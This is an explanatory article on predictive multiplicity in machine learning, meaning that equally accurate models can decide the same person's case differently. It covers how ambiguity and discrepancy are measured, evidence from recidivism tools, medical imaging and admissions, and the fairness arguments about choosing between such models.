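# Predictive multiplicity: when equally accurate models decide the same person's case differently

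## What is predictive multiplicity, and how is it measured?

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models predict an outcome about equally well but give conflicting predictions for the same people. Suppose a lender trains two models to predict which applicants will default on a loan, and each is correct for 80 of every 100 borrowers. For one applicant, the first model predicts repayment and the second predicts default. If the lender uses the second model, it rejects someone it would have accepted using the equally accurate first model.

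Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) introduced the term "predictive multiplicity" and two ways of measuring it in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) treat it as one form of "model multiplicity", which occurs when several models are equally accurate on a task but differ in their internals or their predictions. They also ask how anyone could justify a refusal to an applicant whom another equally accurate model would have accepted.

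### Classifiers, error and the Rashomon set

Most of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier uses facts about a case, such as an applicant's income, debts and past payments, to assign the case to a category, such as "will repay" or "will default". A developer produces one by running a learning procedure on past cases with known outcomes, called the training data. The share of those cases that the classifier gets wrong is its training error. Because a model can fit the quirks of its training cases, developers usually hold back some other cases and measure the share it gets wrong there too, which is the test error. The test error is an estimate of how often the model would be wrong on future applicants, because it comes from a limited sample.

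Developers usually deploy the model with the lowest error, called the baseline model, but many other models are often nearly as accurate. Researchers use the term Rashomon set for all models of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the baseline model's error. The models in this set other than the baseline are the competing models.

The name "Rashomon" goes back to Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He took it from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses report the same facts in court but tell very different stories. His main example is a linear regression that may use only five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and many of the resulting equations typically fit within 1% of the best one. In the three such equations he printed, only one variable appears more than once, with coefficients of −0.6 and −13.2. He also trained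 a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

Breiman worried about explanation. An analyst who uses one equation to identify which variables matter would reach a different conclusion from another equation that fits equally well. The analyst cannot determine which model generated the data, as Rudin (2025) notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Marx and colleagues instead studied conflicting decisions about individuals, because developers now build many models purely to predict, in fields such as lending and criminal justice where the predictions affect people. The explanation problem can occur without conflicting decisions, since two models may rely on different variables and still agree about everyone in the data.

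### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Write $h_0$ for the baseline classifier, $\hat R(h)$ for the share of the $n$ training cases that a classifier $h$ gets wrong, and ε for the error tolerance, the extra error a model may have and still count as competing. Marx and colleagues call the Rashomon set the ε-level set and define it as

$$S_\varepsilon(h_0)=\{h\in\mathcal H:\ \hat R(h)\le \hat R(h_0)+\varepsilon\}.$$

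Here $\mathcal H$ is the type of model, for instance all linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. A problem exhibits predictive multiplicity if at least one model in this set predicts a different outcome from the baseline for at least one training case. Because this condition is easy to meet, two further measures describe how severe the multiplicity is.

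Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one competing model would change:

$$\alpha_\varepsilon(h_0)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{h\in S_\varepsilon(h_0)}\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)].$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if one competing model replaced the baseline:

$$\delta_\varepsilon(h_0)=\max_{h\in S_\varepsilon(h_0)}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)].$$

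The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in where the maximum is. In ambiguity it is inside the sum, so each person's conflicting prediction may come from a different competing model. In discrepancy it is outside the sum, so a single competing model must produce all the conflicts, and discrepancy can never exceed ambiguity. A lender can use discrepancy to see how many applicants could get a different answer after a change of model, and ambiguity to see how many could contest their prediction by pointing to some competing model.

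A small example from Marx and colleagues shows how far apart the two numbers can be. It has 100 points with two yes-or-no features, with 25 at each of the four combinations. The table gives the true label of each group and the predictions of four linear classifiers.

| Features $(x_1,x_2)$ | True label of the 25 points | $h_a$ | $h_b$ | $h_c$ | $h_d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | + |
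| (0, 1) | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | − | + | − | − | − |

No linear classifier can get all four groups right, so the best possible result is to miss one group of 25. Each of the four classifiers misses a different group. Any two of them therefore disagree only on the two groups they miss, which contain 50 of the 100 points, so the discrepancy is 50% even with ε set to zero. With $h_a$ as the baseline, $h_d$ gives a different prediction for the points at (0, 0), $h_c$ for those at (0, 1), $h_b$ for those at (1, 0), and all three for those at (1, 1). The ambiguity is 100% because every point gets a different prediction from at least one other classifier.

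Collecting more data of the same kind would not break the tie, but changing the type of model would. The rule "positive when exactly one feature is 1" classifies all 100 points correctly, and no linear classifier can express it. Multiplicity in this sense therefore depends on both the dataset and the class of models.

The error rate does put a ceiling on discrepancy. Where two binary classifiers disagree about a case, exactly one of them is wrong. The cases on which they disagree therefore cannot outnumber the mistakes of the one plus the mistakes of the other. The baseline's error is $\hat R(h_0)$ and a competing model's is at most $\hat R(h_0)+\varepsilon$, so

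$$\delta_\varepsilon(h_0)\le 2\hat R(h_0)+\varepsilon.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 2 × 25% + 0 = 50%, and the discrepancy reaches this bound because no two classifiers err on the same points. When models share mistakes, as they commonly do, each shared mistake counts toward both models' error but produces no conflict between them, so the discrepancy stays below the bound. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) derived a related worst case for self-consistency, the probability that two models drawn at random from a set agree about a given person, and found substantially higher agreement in practice. Ambiguity has no such bound, as the same 100 points show.

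Many lenders and hospitals use a predicted probability instead of a yes or no. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2023) adapts the measures to probabilities. Ambiguity then counts the people whose estimated risk would change by at least a chosen amount under some competing model. Each person also has a "viable prediction range", from the lowest to the highest risk that any competing model assigns them.

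### Computing the measures

For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues compute both measures exactly with mixed-integer programming, a method for finding a provably optimal solution when some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, those unknowns are 0 or 1 for each person and record whether a candidate classifier agrees with the baseline or whether it errs. To compute discrepancy, they search once for the classifier that agrees with the baseline on the fewest people while keeping its error within ε of the baseline's. To compute ambiguity, they search once per person for the most accurate linear classifier that reverses the baseline's prediction for that person. If that classifier's error is within ε of the baseline's, the person counts towards the ambiguity; otherwise, no competing model can reverse the prediction. The solver tightens an upper and a lower bound on each answer as it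 runs, so if time runs out, the true value still lies between them.

Exhaustive search of this kind is generally infeasible for neural networks, so researchers instead train the same network many times with different random choices and compare the results. This can reveal multiplicity but cannot rule it out, because it misses any competing models that the training runs did not produce. Ambiguity measured this way is therefore best read as a minimum.

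### How much extra error is too much?

Raising ε can increase both measures but never lower them, since a larger tolerance can add models to the set but removes none. Marx and colleagues argue for a tolerance above zero because a model that does slightly worse on the training data may well do better in deployment. They advise making ε large enough that the set very likely contains the model that would do best in deployment. A developer can estimate how large that is from confidence intervals for out-of-sample error, for instance by recomputing the error on many random resamples of the data. Marx and colleagues also plot ambiguity and discrepancy against every value of ε, so that readers can see whether a small change in the tolerance substantially changes the results. Their main results, such as an ambiguity of 44% on the COMPAS recidivism data, use a tolerance of 1%.

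Black and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting models as equivalent when their accuracy is "functionally indistinguishable". Their example is 97.8989% against 97.8990%, though they add that the threshold may depend on the context. A tolerance of one percentage point is 10,000 times larger than the difference in that example. On 100,000 loans, a one-point drop in accuracy means 1,000 more wrong predictions. A lender could fairly argue that the less accurate model is simply worse, and that a borrower whom only that model would accept has no complaint.

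The reply is weaker when the data cannot show that the model is worse. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed 1% with a statistical test. They trained sets of 50 neural networks on medical images and counted a network as worse than the best one only if the confidence intervals for their error rates did not overlap. On breast ultrasound, with only 156 test images, the best network of one architecture had an error rate of 9.6%, and another network's error rate had to reach 21.8% before the intervals separated. On blood cells, with 3,421 test images, the corresponding figures were 0.7% and 1.4%.

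Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping intervals are a lenient standard, and they also ran a paired test, which uses the individual images on which two models differ. For one architecture on abdominal scans, the intervals ruled out only two of the 50 networks, whereas the paired test left only 12% of the alternatives indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. Sample size and the choice of test can therefore both change who counts as affected. It seems safest to report results over a range of tolerances. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) does this with ten tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

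### Same accuracy, different route

Equally accurate models can also work differently while making the same predictions for everyone. Black and colleagues use the term procedural multiplicity for differences in how models reach their predictions, whether or not the predictions agree. They cite two credit-scoring models that make identical predictions, though one model's predictions are explained by gender and the other's by income and tax payments. Predictive multiplicity is strictly a special case of procedural multiplicity, because models that make different predictions must also work differently inside. Black and colleagues keep the terms separate because conflicting outcomes raise legal and moral questions of their own.

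Both forms arise from ordinary development work. After deciding what the model should predict, a developer still has to choose the features, the training cases, the model type and the random seed that sets the model's starting weights. Changing any of these can produce a different model of similar accuracy. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) observe that developers make some of these choices deliberately, such as preferring a simple model because it is easier to interpret, and others by convention. Nobody can predict the effect of the random seed before training.

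To find out how much each source of randomness contributes, Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks, varying only one factor in each pool: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or which units were randomly switched off during training (dropout). Pools with different starting weights often had smaller Rashomon sets (fewer models within the tolerance) than the other pools, but the models in those sets disagreed more. The number of near-equal models is therefore a poor guide to how many people they would treat differently. This is consistent with the rule that a higher ε cannot lower ambiguity, because that rule applies only within one pool.

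### Why better accuracy need not remove disagreement

Models that come close to the best possible predictor, which always picks the likelier outcome given the available facts, must also come close to one another. Black and colleagues derive a limit on how often such models can disagree. Suppose that in every case the probability of the outcome is more than $c$ away from one half. If all the models have error $L$ and the best possible predictor has error $R$, then two models drawn at random disagree on at most $(L-R)/c$ of cases. With $c$ at 0.1, the limit is 20% of people for models whose error is two percentage points above the best possible. At five points above, it is 50%, which is barely a constraint. Black and colleagues judge that real models are far enough from the optimum to leave plenty of room for disagreement.

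Away from the optimum, variance matters, which is how much a model's predictions change with chance differences in training. Black and colleagues measure it as the share of cases on which a randomly drawn model differs from the majority prediction of its set. They prove that the average disagreement between two models is between half and twice the variance. The upper limit holds because two models can disagree only if at least one of them differs from the majority. The lower limit holds because a model that differs from the majority disagrees with at least half the set.

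Flexible models, such as large neural networks, can follow the true pattern more closely than linear models, which lowers one part of their error (the bias), but they are also more sensitive to the accidents of training. Their total error may fall while their variance rises, and they then disagree with each other more often. This can happen even though the share of cases on which two equally accurate models disagree is at most twice their error rate. For example, linear models that are wrong 25% of the time might disagree on 4% of cases, out of a possible 50%, while flexible models that are wrong 8% of the time might disagree on 12%, out of a possible 16%.

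Lockfisch and colleagues found the opposite on two of five medical imaging datasets. They compared a network of 5.3 million parameters with a related one of 19.5 million. On retinal scans and breast ultrasound, the larger network was 4.4 points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 training runs agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. On the other three datasets, accuracy and overall agreement barely changed, although the disputed images were partly different. The result counts against a general rule that bigger models disagree more. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because Black and colleagues claim only that a gain in accuracy *can* come with more disagreement, and because the training runs differed only in the starting weights of the last layer.

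Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, qualify the theory further by proving that models can agree closely without being accurate. Averaging two numerical predictions reduces squared error, and reduces it more the further apart the predictions are. So once making a model larger, or combining more models, has almost stopped reducing the error, two independently trained versions must already make similar predictions, however inaccurate both are. The proof assumes that training gets close to the lowest error possible for models of that size, and it measures agreement by the squared difference between numerical scores. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 for the same applicant count as close agreement on that measure, but a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would refuse the applicant under one model and accept them under the other.

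## How many people's outcomes depend on which model is chosen?

In theory, equally accurate models could agree on nearly every case or disagree on many, so researchers have to use real data to measure how often they disagree. Most of the evidence comes from recidivism prediction, where a model predicts whether a defendant or released prisoner will offend again. In studies so far, the share of cases with conflicting predictions ranges from about 1% to about half, depending on the data, the models and the measure.

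### Recidivism prediction in the United States

Marx and colleagues used eight US datasets, the smallest with 5,380 people and the largest with 114,522. Seven record rearrests and one records failures to appear in court. For each dataset they found the linear classifier with the lowest training error, which was wrong in 31% to 38% of cases. Depending on the dataset, 4% to 53% of people received a different prediction from at least one other linear classifier whose training error was within one percentage point of the lowest. Marx and colleagues call this share ambiguity.

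Two of the datasets describe people whom US authorities had scored with COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Marx and colleagues trained their own classifiers on these records, so their results do not describe the scores from COMPAS. When the classifiers predicted rearrest for any crime, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%.

The 17% comes from a model that is about one percentage point less accurate than the baseline on the training data, with an error of 33.6% against 32.7%. Replacing the baseline with this model would change about 168 predictions per 1,000 people, about 88 from right to wrong and about 80 from wrong to right. Other conflicts occur with no visible loss of accuracy. For one person whom the baseline predicted would be rearrested, the search found a classifier that predicted the opposite and had the same training and test error as the baseline, to one decimal place.

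The share of people affected can also differ by race. When models predicted rearrest for a violent crime, 72.9% of African-Americans had disputed predictions, compared with 37.2% of Caucasians.

Ambiguity counts a person as affected if even one competing model dissents, so it gives no idea of how common the dissent is. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, introduced self-consistency to measure this for each person. They train $B$ models of the same type on random resamples of the training data and count how many predict each outcome for that person. If $B_0$ models predict one outcome and $B_1$ the other, the person's self-consistency is

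$$\widehat{SC}=1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

Self-consistency is the probability that two randomly chosen models agree about a person. It equals 1 when all the models agree and is close to 0.5 when they split evenly. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, each of which combines many decision trees, on COMPAS data. About half the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning at least 19 of the 101 forests contradicted the majority. Nearly a quarter of the people in the test set had a self-consistency close to 0.5, so deciding their cases with a randomly picked forest would have been much like tossing a coin.

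These forests did not have to meet an accuracy threshold. The result therefore shows how much a prediction depends on which past cases happened to be in the training data, and some of the disagreement may come from less accurate forests. Cooper and colleagues also found almost identical self-consistency across racial groups on COMPAS. The racial gap that Marx and colleagues found may therefore depend on the outcome, the type of model or the measure, and not only on the COMPAS records.

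### The RisCanvi study in Catalonia

RisCanvi is a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It combines 43 facts about an inmate into a low, medium or high risk level, which staff consider when they advise on parole and sentence conditions. Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 and worked out who had returned to prison within five years for a new crime. They trained possible replacements for the tool on earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

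The replacements are simple scoring systems that add up whole-number points for each fact. Singh and Castillo first fitted ordinary models using SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Model). They then searched for models whose training error was within one percentage point of the ordinary models' and whose error rates differed less between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They also required that a worse answer on any item could never lower the risk score, so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise it. The search produced 78 models.

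These models gave quite different weights to the same facts but mostly made the same predictions. Two models drawn at random agreed on 91% of people in the test set, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78. For the other 30% or so, the prediction depended on which model was used.

Two models can agree about 91% of people on average while 30% of people are disputed, because a person counts as disputed even when almost all the models agree. If 77 models predict that someone will stay out of prison and one predicts a return, that person is among the disputed 30%, yet two randomly drawn models agree about them 97% of the time. For the overall average to be 91%, two random models must agree on about 70% of the disputed cases, as they would if the models split 64 to 14. Most of the disputed people had scores close to the cut-off between the two predictions.

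SLIM was wrong about 35% of people in the test set. In Singh and Castillo's worst case, 78 models with that error rate would have an average agreement of 54%. The observed agreement was much higher because the models tended to make mistakes about the same people.

Singh and Castillo propose to settle the disputed cases by giving each inmate the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns, so one model that predicts no return to prison is enough to clear someone. They appeal to the legal principle of *favor rei*, under which doubt should benefit the defendant, and they accept that the rule reduces public safety. The table compares the rule with the ordinary SLIM model and the existing tool on the 2019 releases.

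| | False positives: share flagged among those who stayed out | False negatives: share missed among those who returned | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing RisCanvi tool | 5.2% | 84.3% | 55.3% |
| Ordinary SLIM model | 43.0% | 17.0% | 70.0% |
| Lowest-risk rule | 27.8% | 31.1% | 70.6% |

Compared with SLIM, the rule would wrongly flag about 200 fewer of the 1,881 people and miss about 77 more who went on to return to prison. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on those who returned and those who did not, hardly changed, so the rule mainly exchanged one kind of error for the other. Singh and Castillo attribute the rule's good performance partly to most people not returning to prison. They add that the training data lack recently released people who stayed out, because five years must pass before anyone can confirm that they did not return. Both explanations would also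 apply to any other change that lowers scores, such as a higher cut-off for a single model, so the result is weak evidence that the good performance came from resolving disagreements between models.

The lowest-risk rule would wrongly flag 27.8% of the inmates who stay out of prison, compared with 5.2% for the current tool, but it would miss far fewer of those who go back.

### Why the COMPAS and RisCanvi results differ

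Part of the difference comes from comparing a maximum with an average. The 17% discrepancy on COMPAS is the disagreement between the baseline and the competing model that differs from it most. The 91% agreement on RisCanvi, which corresponds to 9% disagreement, is an average over all pairs of models. The 44% ambiguity on COMPAS is best compared with the roughly 30% of Catalan inmates on whom the 78 models were not unanimous. That gap is much smaller than the one between 44% and 9%.

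The searches also differed. Marx and colleagues searched all linear classifiers within the tolerance, whereas Singh and Castillo had only the models their search returned. The search method can greatly change the results. In an informal search using the same COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 logistic regressions that varied only in how strongly the training penalized large coefficients. They found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, compared with 44% and 17% with the exact method. An exhaustive search in Catalonia could also find conflicts for many of the people on whom the 78 models agree. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that their pool cannot show whether some acceptable model would reverse a particular inmate's prediction.

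The COMPAS classifiers only had to be accurate, while the Catalan models also had to treat groups similarly and respond to each fact in the expected direction. Singh and Castillo suggest that these extra conditions may have excluded models that would have disagreed. That is plausible, though a fairness condition can still leave many models to choose from. When Marx and colleagues looked for COMPAS classifiers with the smallest gap in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups, 102 competing models came within 1% of the best on that criterion too.

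Ambiguity also depends on the dataset. It was only 4% on one of the eight US datasets, even though the search was exact and the models had to meet no condition besides accuracy. The Catalan result is therefore less unusual than a comparison with COMPAS alone would suggest.

### Can a small sample of models be trusted?

Most estimates of ambiguity come from a sample of models rather than an exact search. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) tested how much ambiguity a sample misses. They used an algorithm that lists every sufficiently accurate decision tree of a simple kind. On COMPAS data, it found more than two million trees, with an ambiguity of 52%. A sample of 500 trees, trained with varied settings and on varied data, had an ambiguity of 48%.

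Variety among the models mattered more than their number. Frohnapfel and colleagues created an artificial dataset in which the outcome was a coin toss for half the points, so a good sample of models should split about evenly on that half. They trained 10,000 trees with different settings on the same data, and the trees made much the same predictions even on those points. A sample of 200 trees, each trained on a different random resample of the data, came close to an even split. On US census data about employment, too, the sample of models trained without varying the data produced the fewest disputed cases.

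The 1,100 logistic regressions may have shown so little multiplicity partly because they all used the same training data. The 78 Catalan models also shared training data, which is another reason to treat 30% as a minimum.

The 48% and 52% figures are encouragingly close, but they come from small decision trees, and nobody can check large neural networks against a complete list.

One limitation of exact counts is that they include models that ordinary training would rarely or never produce. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal may need only one acceptable model that would have approved them. But a lender who wants to know how many decisions routine retraining would change needs an average over the models its own training process is likely to produce. For the lender, a varied sample of models may be more informative than a complete list.

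### Medical images and language models

In medical image classification, the share of cases that depend on the choice of model can vary widely between tasks. Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,500 networks in all. In their main experiments, the share of test images on which the 50 networks in a set did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cell images to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. The ultrasound figure is less certain because the test set was so small. Both figures may be too low because the networks in a set shared their training data.

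Unanimity did not guarantee a correct diagnosis either, since all 50 networks made the same mistake on some chest X-rays. Lockfisch and colleagues also combined up to ten networks into a group that gave a diagnosis only when all its members agreed. Two such groups usually agreed more often than two single networks did, but they left some images without a diagnosis.

A language model can also change its decision when the same case is worded differently, which is a related problem but distinct from predictive multiplicity. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) took 1,000 complaints from US consumers about financial companies and had language models rewrite each one in 36 styles while keeping the facts the same. Three AI systems then decided whether the complainant should receive money. Depending on the system, two versions of the same complaint got different decisions 2.6% to 6.3%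 of the time. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, but 22.9% of complaints had at least one version with a different outcome from the others. Some rewrites changed a relevant fact, though for GPT-4o-mini the instability was nearly as high among those that passed a fact check. These results measure each model's sensitivity to wording, and Priest did not set out to measure how often two equally accurate language models would disagree about the same text. The results can't be used to compare the two GPT models' decisions on the same text either, because each judged a different set of rewrites.

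### Do disagreements between models reach final decisions?

A conflicting prediction changes someone's outcome only if the final decision follows it. Lockfisch and colleagues did not test whether the conflicts they found would alter treatment. In Catalonia, prison staff and judges consider much more than a risk score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this directly in a randomized experiment at a highly selective US university.

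The university's admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on a model's estimate of the applicant's chance of admission. The researchers built two models with the same features and method, training one on applications from the previous year and the other on applications from the previous two years. The second was about one point better on a standard measure of how well a model ranks applicants, but its older data might have been less relevant to the new applicants, so the researchers considered both equally defensible. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score to show the officers, who did not know which model had produced it.

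The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, or 14,305 people. A little under half of these differences were one point on the ten-point scale. Among applicants with different scores, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, from about 4.0% to 4.4%, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Larger gaps between the two scores did not produce larger or more consistent effects.

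The experiment therefore found no clear sign that the models' disagreements affected admission decisions. But Lee and colleagues can rule out only effects larger than about one percentage point, so they could have missed one that matters to applicants. When the chance of admission is 4%, a one-point increase raises it by about a quarter.

The setting also made a strong effect less likely. Officers read essays and recommendation letters, and the university used the score to guide their attention, never as a cut-off. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the officers gave the score little weight in general or relied on it but ignored modest differences. Either way, we can infer little from the result about a lender that automatically refuses everyone below a threshold, because there a change in score that crosses the threshold changes the decision.

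Evidence from courts is mixed on how much risk scores affect judges' decisions. Lee and colleagues cite a study of felony sentencing in Virginia by Stevenson and Doleac, in which higher risk scores led to longer sentences, although judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores. They also cite a randomized trial by Imai and colleagues, in which giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. How many outcomes the choice of model changes therefore depends partly on how the institution uses the model, which ambiguity does not measure.

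## Is the choice between equally accurate models unfair, and can it be justified?

If two equally accurate models disagree about a loan applicant, the applicant may object to the lender's use of the one that refuses them. Black and colleagues defend this objection with an argument that has four steps:

1. A decision that seriously harms someone, such as refusing a loan, needs a justification.
2. The usual justification is that the decision came from the most accurate model available.
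3. Another equally accurate model would have approved this applicant.
4. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to use the model that refuses the applicant instead of the one that approves them, so the refusal needs some further reason.

The conclusion does not go as far as saying that the lender should have approved the loan. Black and colleagues suggest that accuracy seemed a sufficient reason to use a model because people assumed that only one model could be the most accurate. If that were true, a developer who had found that model would not have had to justify a choice between equally accurate models.

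They call a choice arbitrary if the developer makes it without thought, perhaps without knowing that there were alternatives. A choice is random if someone deliberately leaves it to chance for a reason, as when a housing authority draws lots among equally needy families. An applicant's odds may be the same either way, but the authority can explain why it used chance. A developer who trained and deployed a single network cannot explain why it was better than alternatives nobody considered.

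### Does an arbitrary refusal wrong anyone?

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, deny that private lenders and employers generally owe applicants a non-arbitrary decision. If "arbitrary" means unpredictable, applicants have an interest in predictability but usually no right to it. If it means that no rule governed the decision, the complaint fails because an algorithm follows rules. They think the most plausible meaning is that the lender's method serves the lender's own goals badly. But that would wrong applicants only if the lender owed them a duty to pursue its own profit efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no such duty. They argue that an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but wrongs nobody, unless it had promised to use other criteria or was hiding a bad reason such as race.

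By this definition, choosing any model from the Rashomon set is not arbitrary, because each serves the lender's purpose about equally well. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this point against the usual description of such choices as arbitrary. The dispute is partly about what "arbitrary" means, since a lender can have a good reason to use an accurate model but no reason to choose it over an equally accurate one. It is still disputed whether the lender wrongs the applicant by choosing between such models without a reason.

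Creel and Hellman argue that the serious harm occurs when one system shuts a person out everywhere. In their example, ten of 1,000 job applicants are qualified. One classifier selects nine of them and misses Juan, while an equally accurate one misses only Alice. Juan can apply elsewhere if only one employer uses the classifier that misses him, but he gets no interviews if every employer uses it. Creel and Hellman object to this exclusion whatever its cause, but an arbitrary exclusion is harder to defend because it does not serve the employers either. They note that over a third of the Fortune 100 use the same automated screening firm, HireVue. Separate firms can also make the same mistakes if they train their models on the same data.

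Black and colleagues reply that US credit law targets arbitrariness even when applicants can go elsewhere. The legislative record of the Fair Credit Reporting Act mentions protecting consumers from "inaccurate or arbitrary information" in their credit reports. That act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons, however many competing lenders there are.

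This reply supports their view only indirectly. Black and colleagues acknowledge that these laws require a lender to explain a decision, but not to justify how it makes decisions unless it faces a claim of disparate impact. Creel and Hellman add that explanations have other uses, because they can expose illegal reasons and help applicants correct errors in their records and learn what to improve. A lender could serve all these purposes even if it had picked its model without thought from many equally accurate ones.

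Even in a competitive market, disagreement between models disadvantages applicants. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, point out that job seekers whose predictions vary between models cannot tell which applications deserve the most effort. If an employer updates its model, the steps an applicant took to improve their result under the old model may also make no difference under the new one. Creel and Hellman could accept these points and still deny that applicants have a right to predictability.

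Their objection has much less force in criminal justice, the source of most of the evidence on multiplicity. They make an exception for it themselves, because the stakes are so high that officials have a duty to be accurate. A prisoner also cannot apply for parole elsewhere. The case for demanding a further reason is therefore stronger against public authorities and dominant firms than against one lender among many.

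### Is anyone entitled to the more favorable model?

*Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022), which examines the legality of reducing racial bias, argues that nobody has a claim to any particular model. Suppose an employer replaces its hiring model with an equally accurate one that treats Black applicants better, and a white applicant whom the old model favored complains. Kim answers that no single correct model existed beforehand, so the change did not necessarily take away anything the applicant was entitled to.

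Kim's argument also applies to a borrower who demands the model that would have approved them. It is compatible with the view of Black and colleagues that accuracy does not entitle anyone to a specific prediction or force one on them. Someone who enters a competition has no right to win, but may still expect the judges to have a reason for their choice. Similarly, the borrower can demand a reason for the choice of model, but not the loan itself.

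A harder problem is that, as Black and colleagues concede in a footnote, for any given decision there is in theory an equally accurate model that would reverse it. The lender could add an exception to its model that approves one particular applicant. On 100,000 past loans, this would change at most one prediction, and so change accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points. If the applicant is not in the data, measured accuracy would not change at all. Even someone with no income and a long history of default could point to such a model, so if its existence alone were enough to undermine a refusal, every refusal would be undermined.

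The argument therefore works only for a restricted set of models. A model with an exception for one applicant is not a serious alternative, because nothing justifies treating that applicant differently from others with nearly identical records. A sensible set would contain only models that the lender could have built by ordinary methods and that would pass its other checks. Such limits can greatly reduce the number of people with a complaint. If only linear classifiers count, 96% of the people in one of the US recidivism datasets have none.

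The lender also has to justify how it restricts the set of acceptable models, preferably before it knows whom the restriction helps. Otherwise it could exclude every inconvenient model. An applicant also has a stronger complaint if half of the acceptable models would approve them than if only one in 100 would.

### Three credit scores for one borrower

US credit scores show why people can disagree about whether multiplicity is bad. In a study of 500,000 credit files, the scores from the three main credit bureaus differed by at least 50 points for 29% of consumers. The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, whom Black and colleagues quote, took this as evidence that many of the scores were arbitrary, unless the bureaus had different, undisclosed aims. Black and colleagues think predictive multiplicity probably explains much of the difference, if the bureaus have similar information, predict the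 same outcome and are about equally accurate.

The same differences can also give a borrower a second chance, since someone with a low score at one bureau may get a loan from a lender that uses another. If all three bureaus adopted one model, a borrower with a low score at one would have a low score at all three and would lose that chance. The agreement between their scores also would not justify the choice of that model.

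We cannot determine from the 29% figure which effect matters more, because it does not show how many of the differences crossed a lender's cut-off or how many came from the bureaus holding different records. A second chance also helps only borrowers who keep applying and find a lender that uses a more favorable score.

### Ways to choose between the models

Black and colleagues propose that developers first write down a "meta-rule", a list of properties any acceptable model must have, with a reason for each. For a loan model, the list might require accuracy above 95%, the use of only recent banking activity, and a true positive rate (the share of good borrowers the model correctly identifies) that is nearly equal across demographic groups. Developers should also record the limits on their money, staff and data, so that others can judge whether they searched hard enough for alternatives.

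Several models may still meet all the requirements. Black and colleagues describe three ways to proceed: take a majority vote of the models, pick a model at random for each case, or pick one model at random and use it for everyone. Another option is to resolve doubt in the person's favor, as Singh and Castillo propose for prisoners.

Suppose 70% of the acceptable models refuse a particular loan applicant and 30% approve them. The table shows what happens under each rule. The last column assumes that five lenders have the same set of models and that any random draws are independent.

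| Rule | First application | Second application to the same lender, same facts | Chance of at least one approval from five lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Refusal | Refusal | 0% |
| Random model for each case | 30% chance of approval | Another 30% chance | 83% |
| One random model for everyone | 30% chance of approval | Same answer as before | 83% |
| Doubt favors the applicant | Approval | Approval | 100% |

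The 70% is not the applicant's probability of default. Every model might estimate that probability to be close to the cut-off, with most estimates slightly above it.

A majority vote gives consistent answers, which is why Black and colleagues recommend it for central authorities such as governments. But it refuses this applicant just as firmly as someone whom every model refuses, and if all lenders used similar votes, they would all refuse this applicant. The result also depends on which models the developer trained. With different training data, perhaps only 45% of the models would have refused this applicant, and the majority would have approved the application.

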